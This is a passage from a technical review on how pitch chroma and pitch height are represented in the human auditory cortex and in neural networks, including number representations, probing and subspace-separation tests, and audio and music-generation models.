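With pure tones, the response grew with distance, by about as much from 0.5 to 1 octave as from 1 to 1.5, with no dip at one octave. The comparison with complex tones is imperfect because the pure-tone probe was near 500 Hz and the complex-tone probe near 125 Hz. But pure tones are the obvious control because they have no harmonics to share, and with them this measure showed no sign of chroma.

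Briley and colleagues suggest that the responses differ because pure tones mainly drove a frequency map in the primary auditory cortex and barely reached the neurons that follow chroma. The response to pure tones peaked after about 101 milliseconds, compared with 147 for the unresolved sounds. In a third experiment, with eight people and 64 electrodes, they traced the pure-tone response to a spot near the centre of the primary auditory cortex. The response to unresolved sounds was centred about 7 millimetres further out in the left hemisphere and 8 millimetres further forward in the right.

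The forward shift on the right matches what Warren and colleagues found, but the third experiment used only separations of 1.5 octaves, so it located the response to a complex sound rather than the dip at the octave. The word "mapping" in the paper's title also goes further than the data, because adaptation can show that notes an octave apart share neurons but not how those neurons are laid out. Briley and colleagues cite an fMRI study of macaques that found pitch arranged in a straight line in the midbrain, and they suggest that the cortex might arrange it in a circle.

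The pure-tone result is hard to reconcile with a simple link between brain and behaviour, because Wagner and colleagues' students and Jacoby and colleagues' US singers used chroma with pure tones. Briley and colleagues acknowledge that a more general code for pitch may exist at a later stage, or may operate only when people listen actively.

Regev, Nelken and Deouell (2019), in *Evidence for linear but not helical automatic representation of pitch...*, tested the role of active listening. They measured the mismatch negativity, a brief negative voltage in the EEG after a sound that breaks a regular pattern, which occurs even when people aren't paying attention. Musicians first learned to classify tones from four octaves by chroma alone. In one experiment, 21 musicians told C from G, and in the other, 27 told C from F♯, a tritone away. They then passively heard sequences in which occasional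 tones differed from the rest in height or chroma. Finally, they actively listened for the chroma changes.

When the musicians paid attention, they accurately detected changes of chroma in both pure and complex tones. When they listened passively, changes of height produced a mismatch response, as did changes of chroma in complex tones. Changes of chroma in pure tones produced no significant response, even in people who had made no errors in the active tasks. Regev and colleagues conclude that without attention the brain represents height but not chroma, which may need attention and working memory.

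The two papers reach opposite conclusions from similar data because they interpret the response to complex tones differently. In both, passive listeners showed an effect of chroma with complex tones and none with pure tones. A change from C to F♯ also adds harmonics that the Cs lacked, so a brain that only registers new frequencies would give a mismatch response. If that explains the effect, Regev and colleagues are right to discount it. But the earlier study's results with unresolved sounds suggest that overlapping harmonics are not the whole explanation. The safest reading is that the auditory cortex responds automatically to something that repeats every octave in complex sounds, and that people need to attend in order to use chroma in pure tones.

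If a musician can perform perfectly without a mismatch response to chroma, the absence of that response can't settle what any listener, including a baby, hears. *Finding the pitch of the missing fundamental in infants* used the mismatch response to test whether infants combine harmonics into a single pitch, and found that they did from four months but not at three. Demany and Armand's infants, however, reacted to octaves at three months.

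### Neurons that prefer several frequencies

A neuron that responded best to several frequencies an octave apart could track chroma without a separate brain region for it. *Representation of pitch chroma by multi-peak spectral tuning in human auditory cortex* (Moerel, De Martino and colleagues, 2015) looked for such tuning with a 7-tesla scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than most hospital scanners. An earlier paper, *Processing of natural sounds*, had used responses to such sounds to sort the auditory cortex into five groups by their frequency preferences. Only two groups had a single preferred frequency, and about 60% of the populations of neurons responded to several.

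In the first of two experiments, Moerel and colleagues estimated these preferences and identified populations with peaks an octave apart. They then examined how the cortex represented musical notes. They found that the octave-tuned populations represented the notes by chroma, and they found no such pattern in the other populations. The octave tuning predicted which notes people hear as similar better than distance in frequency did.

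Part of this result is almost inevitable, because a population that responds to both 440 and 880 Hz will respond similarly to A4 and A5. The contrast with the other populations is more informative, because it shows that chroma is not spread evenly through the auditory cortex. However, fMRI cannot show whether single neurons have this tuning. Each measurement pools many cells, so a mixture of neurons preferring 440 Hz and neurons preferring 880 Hz would look the same as neurons that each respond to both.

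*Processing of harmonics in the lateral belt of macaque auditory cortex* reports that 63 of 205 neurons tested with pure tones in semitone steps had more than one preferred frequency. According to *The harmonic organization of auditory cortex*, each auditory nerve fibre has only one preferred frequency. Neurons with a second first appear in the cochlear nucleus, where the nerve enters the brain, and become more common towards the cortex. The brain must therefore build such tuning by combining inputs. According to the same review, harmonic distortion in the sound equipment can imitate a second preferred frequency; such distortion may also have affected the results of the 1943 rat experiment.

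A neuron that follows chroma must have response peaks only at doublings of a frequency, so a preference for several harmonics isn't enough. For example, a neuron that responds to 440, 880 and 1,320 Hz prefers the first three harmonics of A4, but the third is an E. The neuron would be good at detecting a voice or a stringed instrument, but its response wouldn't distinguish A from E.

### Reading height and chroma over time

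Researchers can train a decoder, the equivalent of a probe for a network, to identify, from the EEG or MEG signal at each moment, which tone a person heard. Chang, Poeppel and Teng (2025) applied this approach to people listening to different pitches in *Temporally dissociable neural representations of pitch height and chroma*. Height and chroma had different time courses within a network of auditory and frontal areas, and height was more prominent. They are separate in the sense that the decodable information about each develops differently over time, but both could still come from the same neurons. The difference in prominence also matters, because a decoder usually detects a stronger signal sooner, even if both signals begin together.

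Other decoding studies are less useful for this question. In *Dynamics of Pitch Perception in the Auditory Cortex*, Abrams, Marantz and colleagues could decode pitch in 28 people from about 85 milliseconds for harmonic tones and about 95 for pure tones, but they treated pitch as a single property. *Cortical representation of musical pitch in event-related potentials* found distinct EEG patterns for the notes of one C major scale. The paper acknowledges that this design may not separate chroma from height, and suggests testing other octaves. Within a single octave, each note has its own chroma and height, so a decoder could use either to tell the notes apart. Training the decoder on octave four and testing it on octave five would be a much better test.

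A decoder can recover pitch class without recovering the chroma circle. In *Decoding the dynamic representation of musical pitch from human brain activity*, Sankaran, Thompson and colleagues (2018) played notes after a musical context and measured how easily the notes could be told apart from MEG signals. The tonal hierarchy, which ranks notes by how stable they sound in the current key, best described the differences. In this hierarchy, C and G are close, although they lie almost opposite each other on the chroma circle. Briley and colleagues' listeners, who heard isolated pairs of sounds, showed no sign of this ranking. As in the behavioural experiments, context seems to change which similarities appear.

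### From recording to use

None of these experiments changed the activity that represents chroma to test whether hearing changed with it. Adaptation comes closest, since the adapter alters how neurons respond to the probe, but the adapter is a sound and affects everything that responds to it, not only the activity that represents chroma.

Chroma can be present in brain recordings, yet reading it out in the most natural way can give the wrong answer about perception. *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* (2024) used recordings of single neurons in awake ferrets, and MEG in humans, during half-octave steps between Shepard tones. The tones played beforehand can decide whether such a step seems to rise or fall, and they left nearby neurons less responsive for about a second. Decoding each tone's position on the chroma circle and taking the difference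 gave the opposite of the direction people hear. Neurons that prefer rising or falling sounds gave the right direction.

Brain surgery is a cruder intervention. Kim and Knösche describe two case reports of people with absolute pitch who could still recognise notes after epilepsy surgery. Surgeons had removed the front of the left temporal lobe in one, and the right amygdala and hippocampus in the other. In these two people, recognising chroma therefore doesn't seem to depend on the structures removed. Kim and Knösche suspect that an area towards the front of the right auditory cortex, which neither operation targeted, is involved in extracting chroma.

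## Stating what separation would mean in a network

Researchers can record and alter every activation in a network, so they can test for separation more directly than in a brain. They still need to say which kind of separation they have tested. The table lists six claims, from weakest to strongest, using a number's last digit as the periodic category and its size as the magnitude.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
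|---|---|---|
| A periodic component exists | Measure how strongly activations vary at each period as the number increases | No peak at a period of 10 |
| A probe can read the class | Train a probe for the last digit on some decades and test it on others | Accuracy at chance |
| A probe can read the magnitude | Train a probe for the tens on some last digits and test it on others | Accuracy at chance |
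| Class and magnitude lie in different subspaces | Remove the directions that hold one and retrain a probe for the other | The retrained probe fails |
| Each can change without the other | Swap one subspace between two prompts | Both answers change, or neither does |
| Different computations use them | Delete each subspace in turn and give the network two tasks | Each deletion harms both tasks equally |

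*Six claims about separation in a network.*

### Finding a period

A Fourier transform takes the activations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and measures how strongly they vary at each frequency. If the activations have no power at one cycle per ten numbers, or at multiples of that frequency, then the average activation is the same for all ten last digits. Fu and colleagues prove that no linear probe can then identify the last digit better than chance.

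The reverse doesn't hold. With n = 10q + r as before, suppose the activation is a single number, Ar + Bq, where A sets the distance between the class averages and B sets the spread within each class. With A = 1 and B = 10, the activation equals n. Between 0 and 99, the numbers ending in 7 average 52 and those ending in 3 average 48, but each class stretches over 90 units, so a linear probe can hardly tell them apart. Other values of B produce a clear peak at a period of 10 but leave the classes just as hard to tell apart.

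Plots can also mislead because most of them use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that this method turns smooth data into waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes two signs of these phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance.

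Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out the geometry to expect when how often two words occur together depends only on the time between them. For months, which wrap round, the components are waves that come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of equal strength that complete the same whole number of cycles per year. For historical years, which don't wrap round, each component has a separate frequency and the curve is an open loop. A ring that reflects a real cycle should therefore have two directions that share a frequency, and December should be about as close to January as June is to July.

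### Reading the class and the magnitude

A probe for the last digit should be tested on decades left out of its training, just as a pitch-class decoder trained on octave four should be tested on octave five. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalization. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* calls a variable's format abstract when a linear decoder passes such a test. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applies the test to objects that differ in colour, shape and width, training a colour decoder on some combinations and testing it on the rest. If a probe trained on numbers below 50 fails on those above, the network may represent the 7 in 47 and the 7 in 87 with unrelated signals.

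Testing on new sentences that contain the same numbers is much weaker, because a flexible probe can memorise that 47 goes with 7. One safeguard is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher trains the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Accuracy also has to be compared with chance, since 55% is barely better than guessing whether a number is odd or even, but far better than guessing its last digit, where chance is 10%.

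Magnitude is harder to test because the remainder is part of the number. Suppose the sample has N values that cover whole cycles of period T. The remainder r and the cycle count q then vary independently, so the covariance of n = Tq + r with r is just the variance of r. For evenly spaced values,

var(r) = (T² − 1)/12  and  var(n) = (N² − 1)/12

and the correlation of n with r is

√[var(r) / var(n)] = √[(T² − 1)/(N² − 1)] ≈ T/N

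This is roughly one divided by the number of cycles.

| Sample | Period | Cycles | Correlation of value with remainder | Variance in value explained by a circle alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 24 months | 12 | 2 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 36 semitones | 12 | 3 | 0.33 | 7% |
| Numbers 0–99 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| Numbers 0–999 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | Below 0.01% |

*How far a periodic category can pass for magnitude.*

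The last column assumes a network that represents the months as a perfect circle and does not represent magnitude. A linear probe for the month's number would still explain 63% of the variance over a single year, because the circle's coordinates vary with the month, so a result like that is not evidence that a network represents magnitude.

With enough cycles, predicting q instead of n removes the problem, because q is uncorrelated with the remainder over whole cycles. In a single cycle, q never changes, so there is nothing to predict. With two cycles, q has only two values, so a successful probe might have found a line or just a marker for "next year". Experiments with few cycles therefore can't distinguish a line from a marker, however accurate the probe is.

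### Reducible and irreducible features

A network could pass both probe tests without keeping class and magnitude in different subspaces. Suppose it stored r + 0.05q along one direction, where r is the last digit and q is the number of tens, so that 47 became 7.2 and 39 became 9.15. A flexible probe could read the last digit from the whole part and the tens from the fraction, but removing that direction would remove both.

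Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a definition of when a feature has parts. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to some of a model's inputs. It is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, whose probability distribution meets at least one of two conditions:

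- The distribution is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Knowing a then says nothing about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The distribution is a mixture of two that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. For some of the inputs, b stays at zero and only a varies. Their example is a code for dog breeds with a separate signal for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Since real activations never meet such conditions exactly, Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is

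S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one group of coordinates reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A score near zero means that the feature splits. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow flat band, whose half-width is a small fraction ε of the points' typical distance from its centre. A high share means that the feature is probably a mixture.

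The mixture index differs between a chroma circle and a bare set of pitch classes. If twelve pitch classes lie evenly around a circle and ε is 0.1, no band holds more than three of them. If the network instead has twelve unrelated signals, one for each class, a band around zero on any one signal holds the other eleven classes. But a ring isn't always irreducible. Four seasons evenly spaced around a circle form a square, and the two coordinates along its sides are independent, so under this definition they are two separate yes-or-no features.

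If the helix's height depends only on q, all the numbers in the forties are at the same height. The last digit and the tens are independent over whole cycles, so the feature splits into a circle and a line. If the height instead follows n exactly, as on the helix for pitch, it determines the angle. The mutual information between the circle and the line is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is all the information in the last digit. This helix doesn't split into a circle and a line, even though the two occupy perpendicular directions.

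Most networks probably fall between these cases because their activations are noisy. If noise blurs the height by half a turn or more, the height gives almost no information about the angle, except near the ends of the range. A network with exact last digits and only a rough representation of size would therefore count as separating the two, while one with a precise number line would not. This is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on measurement. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues estimate mutual information by sorting scaled coordinates into bins 0.15 wide. If the numbers 0–99 lay on a line scaled to a standard deviation of 1, each bin would hold about four consecutive numbers, which narrows down the last digit considerably. With 0–999, each bin would hold about 43, which gives almost no information about the last digit.

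Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. It depends on which inputs occur as well as on the network. For example, if large numbers in ordinary text tend to be round, their last digits and tens are not independent in that text, no matter how the network stores them. Researchers can avoid this by sampling every number equally often, but the result then describes their sample, not ordinary text.

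Engels and colleagues call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the cosine between any direction in one and any direction in the other is at most δ in absolute value. In a space of 4,800 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so nearly perpendicular subspaces are expected and are weak evidence of separation. Removing one subspace and retraining the probe for the other property is a more demanding test than measuring the angles between subspaces.

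Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, search for subspaces without first choosing a property to look for. They rotate the activation space so that points within each subspace lie as close as possible to their nearest neighbours, which makes the subspaces as independent as possible. They merge any pair of subspaces whose mutual information stays above a threshold. The method might therefore keep a circle separate from a rough line but merge it with a precise one.

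### Changing one without the other

Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on interventions, but set it aside because it requires a particular set of prompts. That requirement is an advantage for the stronger claims, because the claim that a network can change a number's last digit without changing its size only makes sense for questions that depend on the digit or the size.

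Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, provide suitable scores. Their tests concern facts such as a city's country and language. They use the same kind of swap as before, with part of the activation coming from a prompt about a second, donor city. The Cause score is how often the targeted fact changes to match the donor city, and the Isolate score is how often the other facts stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two:

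Disentangle = ½(Cause + Isolate)

After the earlier swap of the last-digit plane from 39 into 47, the network should answer 9 when asked for the last digit, but still answer yes when asked whether the number exceeds 45. If the magnitude line is swapped instead, it should answer 7 to the first question and no to the second.

An average of 0.5 across Cause and Isolate means very little, because an intervention that does nothing scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolate, while replacing the whole activation scores close to 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolate. *MIB* (2025) compares swapping the whole activation with swapping only a subspace trained to isolate a city's country in the language model Gemma-2 2B. Swapping the whole activation gave accuracy of around 50% or lower, while swapping the subspace gave high accuracy in the middle layers.

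Some facts can't change independently even in principle. Huang and colleagues point out that a country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Similarly, a number's exact value determines its last digit, so a test of separation has to use the tens or an approximate size as the magnitude. Huang and colleagues also warn that a model may not allow two attributes to be fully separated, and they consider this failure informative about how the model organises its knowledge.

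Showing that different computations use the two subspaces requires a double dissociation, a standard that neuroscientists developed for studying brain damage. Damage to one region should impair one ability and spare another, and damage to a second region should do the reverse. Similarly, deleting the periodic features should stop the network from telling whether 47 is odd but leave it able to rank 47 above 39, and deleting the magnitude line should have the opposite effect. One deletion isn't enough, because the task it impairs may just be easier to disrupt.

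Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show why the test should use subspaces as well as single neurons. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on several tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with one common type of neuron, deleting the neurons most specific to each task produced no double dissociation (an index of 0.00). Deleting subspaces at right angles to each other gave an index of 0.37, and allowing other angles gave 0.47. The networks did separate the tasks, but most neurons took part in both.

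Saha and colleagues' evidence from language models is less direct. They tested whether sentences with similar meanings were neighbours in one subspace and sentences with similar grammar were neighbours in another. The results support different subspaces, but they don't show whether different computations use them.

### How residue classes differ from octaves

Even a network that passed every test might not organise numbers as hearing organises pitch. Octaves repeat at equal steps in the logarithm of frequency, while last digits repeat at equal steps in the number itself. If a network represents size on a logarithmic scale, the turn from 10 to 20 rises by one doubling, but the turn from 90 to 100 rises by only about 0.15 of a doubling. The turns of the spiral therefore get closer together as the numbers grow, and a formula that assumes an evenly spaced helix would fit it badly.

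Hearing also has one dominant period, the octave, whereas number codes have several, only some of which are independent of each other. Over whole cycles of ten, knowing whether a number is odd doesn't help predict its remainder on division by 5, so a last-digit category built from the two is reducible. But a number's position on a circle of period 10 also determines whether it is odd. If a researcher deleted only that circle and the network could still tell odd from even, a separate feature of period 2 might be responsible, so the deletion has to cover every period that carries the class.

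A periodic feature can serve as a magnitude if the values cover less than a full turn. Over half a turn, the best straight line through the sine explains nearly 99% of the variance in position. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe can read historical years from sinusoidal components alone, and that each faster wave added makes the reading more precise. A feature of period 1,000 would be nearly linear over the numbers 0–99. So whether to call a feature a category or a magnitude depends on the range of values as well as the period.

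Several periods together can identify a number without a line. Take a code with ideal circles at periods 100, 50, 20, 10 and 5, and an odd–even feature. It gives every number from 0 to 99 a distinct activation, and a linear probe for size would explain about 79% of the variance. But all its periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 get the same activation. When Feucht and colleagues moved an intermediate sum of 14 from a question about months into an addition problem, the model's probabilities for both 14 and 114 rose. They suggest that reasoning about months does not require the model to represent hundreds. A test for magnitude should therefore train a probe on one range of numbers and evaluate it on another that lies beyond the longest period.

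Weekdays raise a more basic problem, because a weekday taken alone has no equivalent of pitch height. A4 is higher than A3, but the list of seven days contains only one Monday. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 only gives their positions within a single cycle, where the correlation between value and remainder is exactly 1. A network could therefore have a perfect weekday circle and nothing that corresponds to pitch height. To test for separation, a researcher needs quantities that continue past Sunday, such as dates or the number of days in a question about ten days after Monday. Months allow the same approach. Feucht and colleagues found that the model kept sums of 9 and 21 distinct, although both lead to September.

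## Testing networks that process sound

Audio networks allow the most direct comparison with hearing, because researchers can give them the same notes that they play to people. The harmonics shared by notes an octave apart are again a problem, because a network that merely registers them can appear to represent chroma.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares the likenesses among a set of notes inside a network with those that a theory predicts. Grasse and Tata applied it to the 36 notes of octaves four to six, in five steps:

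1. Play each note to the network and record the activation.
2. Calculate the dissimilarity of every pair of notes as 1 − |r|, where r is now the correlation between the two activations. The 36 notes make 630 pairs, and their values fill a table called a dissimilarity matrix.
3. Draw up two ideal matrices. In the one for pitch height, dissimilarity grows with the distance between the notes. In the one for chroma, it is lowest for notes one or two octaves apart.
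4. Rank the pairs in each matrix from most to least alike, and correlate the network's ranks with the ideal ones. A score of 1 means that the order is the same.
5. Estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score that any ideal matrix could reach.

The last step needs several matrices for each network, so Grasse and Tata made one for each of 30 instruments (ten flutes, ten guitars and ten keyboards) from NSynth, a collection of synthesised notes. Correlating each instrument's matrix with those of the others gives the lower bound of the ceiling, and including the instrument's own matrix in the comparison gives the upper bound. If flutes and guitars produce very different matrices, no single theory can match both, and the ceiling is low.

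Ranks can be compared without knowing the exact scale of the dissimilarities, but they can hide a weak effect of chroma. On the helix with r = 1 and h = 3, for example, ranking all 630 pairs by distance gives the same order as on a straight line, so a network with that helix would get the same chroma score as one with only pitch height. That score would be about −0.13 against a chroma matrix that only distinguishes "same pitch class" from "different", because the 36 pairs that share a chroma are 16 semitones apart on average, compared with about 12 for all pairs. Against a matrix based on distance around the circle, it would be about 0.01. So a low score means that chroma is not prominent, but the network may still represent it.

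### Hearing music and transcribing it

Grasse and Tata tested five networks. Wav2Vec 2.0 and Data2Vec had learned from unlabelled speech by filling in masked stretches of the recordings, and MERT had learned from music in a similar way. Whisper had learned to turn speech into text, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer to label sounds.

The researchers then trained Wav2Vec 2.0 and Data2Vec for another 50,000 steps on 460 hours of speech and 460 hours of music, still without labels. Finally, they trained both networks to transcribe piano music from MAESTRO, which contains 200 hours of piano competition recordings. The networks had to predict which of the 88 keys were sounding at each moment.

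| Network | Training | Chroma equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, Data2Vec | Unlabelled speech | No |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, Data2Vec | Unlabelled speech and music | No |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, Data2Vec | Speech recognition | No |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, Data2Vec | Piano transcription | Yes |
| Whisper | Speech recognition | No |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Labelling sounds | No |
| MERT | Unlabelled music | No, but some likeness at musical intervals |

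*Results from Grasse and Tata. All the networks represented pitch height.*

The main control is the speech-recognition versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 and Data2Vec. They were also trained on labels but don't show chroma equivalence, so labelled training in general doesn't produce it. Grasse and Tata conclude that mere exposure to music is not enough and that chroma equivalence emerges when a network is trained on a musical task. Many non-musicians perceive chroma equivalence, so they don't think people need musical training, but they suggest that ordinary music listening may involve learning similar computations.

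The exposure stage used music from a large, general collection, while the transcription stage used only piano, so differences between the two stages could come partly from the music rather than the task. Training the same networks on the MAESTRO recordings without the labels would show whether the piano sound alone makes a difference.

It is also odd that transcription brings octaves together, because A3 and A4 are labelled as separate keys and the network is penalised for confusing them. One possible reason is that pianists often play both notes of an octave at once. Another is that every harmonic of A4 is also a harmonic of A3, so the network has to distinguish a second note at 440 Hz from a harmonic of the first. Grasse and Tata suggest something close to this second explanation, and propose comparing music with one note at a time to music with several, over narrow and wide ranges. Training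 on random chords, in which octaves are no more common than other intervals, would test the first explanation.

They acknowledge that they tried only two labelled tasks on these networks, and that tasks unrelated to music might also produce chroma equivalence. Their example is vocal mimicry, in which children have to reproduce speech from adults whose voices lie in a different octave. A network could learn to do the same.

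### Could shared harmonics explain the result?

Grasse and Tata also analysed some fixed transforms of the sound, which involve no learning. One, the constant-Q transform, did show chroma equivalence. It measures the energy in frequency bands that are evenly spaced in octaves. Grasse and Tata expected the result because the transform's design follows the Western scale, but the likeness between octaves almost certainly comes from the harmonics of the instruments. Even spacing doesn't make octaves alike. Pure tones at 440 and 880 Hz would activate different bands, and engineers who want chroma from this transform have to add up the bands across octaves.

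Harmonics can't fully explain the trained networks' results, because the networks received the same test notes before and after the transcription training. But to transcribe several piano notes at once, a network probably has to separate their harmonics. If it learned to do that, its activations would become more like the constant-Q transform, and octaves would look alike in both for the same reason.

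Chroma and shared harmonics make different predictions for other intervals:

| Interval | Semitones | Distance across the chroma circle (largest = 1) | Share of the lower note's harmonics that the higher note also has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major third | 4 | 0.87 | 1/5 |
| Tritone | 6 | 1.00 | Almost none |
| Fifth | 7 | 0.97 | 1/3 |
| Octave | 12 | 0.00 | 1/2 |
| Octave and a fifth | 19 | 0.97 | 1/3 |
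| Two octaves | 24 | 0.00 | 1/4 |

*Predictions for notes with full sets of harmonics, counting near-coincidences as shared.*

As in the brain recordings, the fifth is the most useful test, because only shared harmonics would make it stand out as similar. MERT's pattern fits shared harmonics. Grasse and Tata describe it as similarity at the octave, fifth and third, the intervals of a major chord, and mention overlapping harmonics as a possible cause. MERT was also trained partly to reproduce the constant-Q transform, whose own matrix shows similarity at the fifth and third.

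A direct control would keep the octave but remove the shared harmonics. Researchers could give the transcription-trained networks an A3 with only odd harmonics (220, 660, 1,100 Hz and so on) and an ordinary A4 (440, 880, 1,320 Hz and so on), which have no frequency in common. If the networks still represented these two notes as more alike than A3 and G♯4 or A♯4 prepared in the same way, shared harmonics couldn't be the reason. Unlike the unresolved harmonics in the brain recordings, this control doesn't depend on the human ear. In a related project, *Modeling the Missing Fundamental* (Grasse and Tata, 2026) tested people and audio networks with tones that lack their fundamental, which also separates a note's pitch from part of its spectrum.

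Even with that control, similarity analysis wouldn't establish the stronger kinds of separation. A network can score well for both height and chroma when the same directions encode both. The method also doesn't change the activations, so it can't show whether the network uses the similarity between notes an octave apart when it transcribes.

### Helices in sound without a network

Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019) found a helix without using a neural network in *Learning the Helix Topology of Musical Pitch*. They used the constant-Q transform to measure the energy in 72 frequency bands over three octaves in 1,212 recordings of single notes, then calculated the correlation between each pair of bands across the recordings. An algorithm called Isomap linked each band to the three bands it correlated with most strongly and arranged the bands in space so that the distances between them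 matched the shortest routes through the links.

The bands formed a helix with one turn per octave, although the algorithm had no information about octaves. Notes with energy at 440 Hz tend to have energy at 880 Hz too, so the energy in those two bands is correlated.

The shape depended on the sounds and the settings. Trumpet notes alone gave a helix, but harp notes, which have little energy at twice the fundamental, gave a straight line. With two partners per band instead of three, the helix broke into lobes, and with five it became more tangled as fourths and fifths also began to affect it. Spoken vowels produced a partial circle in the middle frequencies, and city noise produced no circle.

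To replace judgment by eye, Sridhar and Lostanlen (2020), in *Helicality*, fitted a helix to such arrangements and scored the fit:

H = 1 / (mean squared distance between the points and the fitted helix)

Musical notes scored 0.54, speech 0.30 and drum hits 0.28, in the expected order. But drum hits have no clear octave structure, so their score is roughly what no effect would produce, and speech scored barely higher. Among instruments, the horn scored 0.94 and the trumpet only 0.34, which surprised the researchers because trumpet notes have strong harmonics. They note that nobody has yet compared the measure with human perception.

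The same analysis of a network's input is therefore a necessary baseline for any helix in its activations.

### Pitch inside music generators

Researchers have mostly studied two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen. Both first compress sound into tokens, then use a large network to predict the tokens one after another.

Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, trained probes to identify the pitch class of single notes from nine octaves and 92 instruments. Chance was 8.3%. The probes reached 95.1% for Jukebox and between 85.1% and 89.7% for three sizes of MusicGen, with the smallest scoring highest. A hand-designed chroma measure reached 95.4% without any trained network. An ordinary spectrogram reached 71.2%, and the compressed sound that enters MusicGen's main network 72.9%. The main network therefore seems to make pitch class easier to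 read, although part of the gain may be due to its much longer activation vectors. The test notes came from the same octaves as the training notes, so a flexible probe could have learned the A in each octave separately.

Yagi and colleagues looked for the helix itself. They gave both generators 36 notes from each of the 92 instruments, took the five directions in which the activations varied most, and fitted a helix to every combination of three. Each instrument's score was its best helicality in any layer. The average was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, and every instrument scored above the 0.371 they got from random points. These scores can't be compared with those of Sridhar and Lostanlen, because the points are different and the score depends on their scale, so that doubling all distances would cut it to a quarter.

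Random points are an easy standard to beat, since even a smooth curve with no repetition would probably fit better. In Jukebox, each instrument also had 720 chances at a good score, from ten combinations of directions in each of 72 layers. The fit allowed one turn every four to twelve semitones, so it could not find a period longer than an octave. A high score also doesn't always show that the network represents chroma. The helix for one electric guitar made two turns per octave, which puts A and D♯ at the same angle, although they are opposite each other on the chroma circle.

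Their experiment with artificial tones gives more evidence about the cause. They built tones from 137 combinations of partials and strengths. The best combination in Jukebox had partials only at octaves (half, one, two, four and eight times the main frequency) and scored 7.74, while a pure tone scored 0.62. Partials at two, four and eight times the main frequency generally raised the score, and those at three, five, six and seven times lowered it.

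Yagi and colleagues think this agrees with human octave equivalence, but it also fits a simpler explanation. When the best tone moves up an octave, four of its five partials stay where they were, as in a Shepard tone, so the circle is already in the input. US singers, by contrast, matched chroma even with pure tones. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the helix arises in the main network or earlier. Fitting the helix to the compressed sound as well would help settle this.

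### Rings, chains and interventions

*From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) gives the best sign so far that a network treats the repeating and non-repeating aspects of pitch separately. Lin and Xia studied MuQ and MusicFM, two networks trained on music recordings, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) had already linked such features to pitch, loudness and timbre in compressed audio. Lin and Xia trained one autoencoder on the original recordings and others on copies shifted in semitone steps, then matched each feature to the one that represented the same thing a semitone higher.

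In these networks, some of the links between features formed rings of twelve. They led from the feature for C major chords to C♯ major, D major and so on, then back to C major. Others connected melody features in a long open chain that followed the melody and didn't return to its start after an octave.

Lin and Xia caution that the number twelve may come from their choice of semitone shifts. That choice would explain the number of steps better than it would explain the return to the start. But the return is weaker evidence than a similarity between A4 and A5, because chords in real recordings usually spread over several octaves, and a C major chord is C major in any of them. Each ring is also a set of separate features in a known order, which is closer to pitch class than to a continuous chroma circle. The features are ordered by semitones, whereas *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord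 Embeddings* (2026) describes a circle of fifths.

Lin and Xia also found that probes could read the tonic, or home note, of a key from MuQ, but the autoencoders had no feature for it. They suspect that the probes assembled the tonic from chord information, so a successful probe may not mean that the network has a separate feature for what the probe reads.

Interventions show that generators use some of the information that probes find. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) found a direction for each of the twelve pitch classes in MusicGen and added it to the activations during generation. A classifier detected the target note in 23% of clips at the weakest setting and 82% at the strongest, compared with 44% when the note was requested only in the text prompt. The classifier was the researchers' own probe, applied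 to MusicGen's activations for the finished clips, so an independent pitch detector would be more convincing. The score also covers only pitch class. In the terms used for facts about cities, it measures Cause but not Isolate, because a clip with more As could also have become higher or lower overall.

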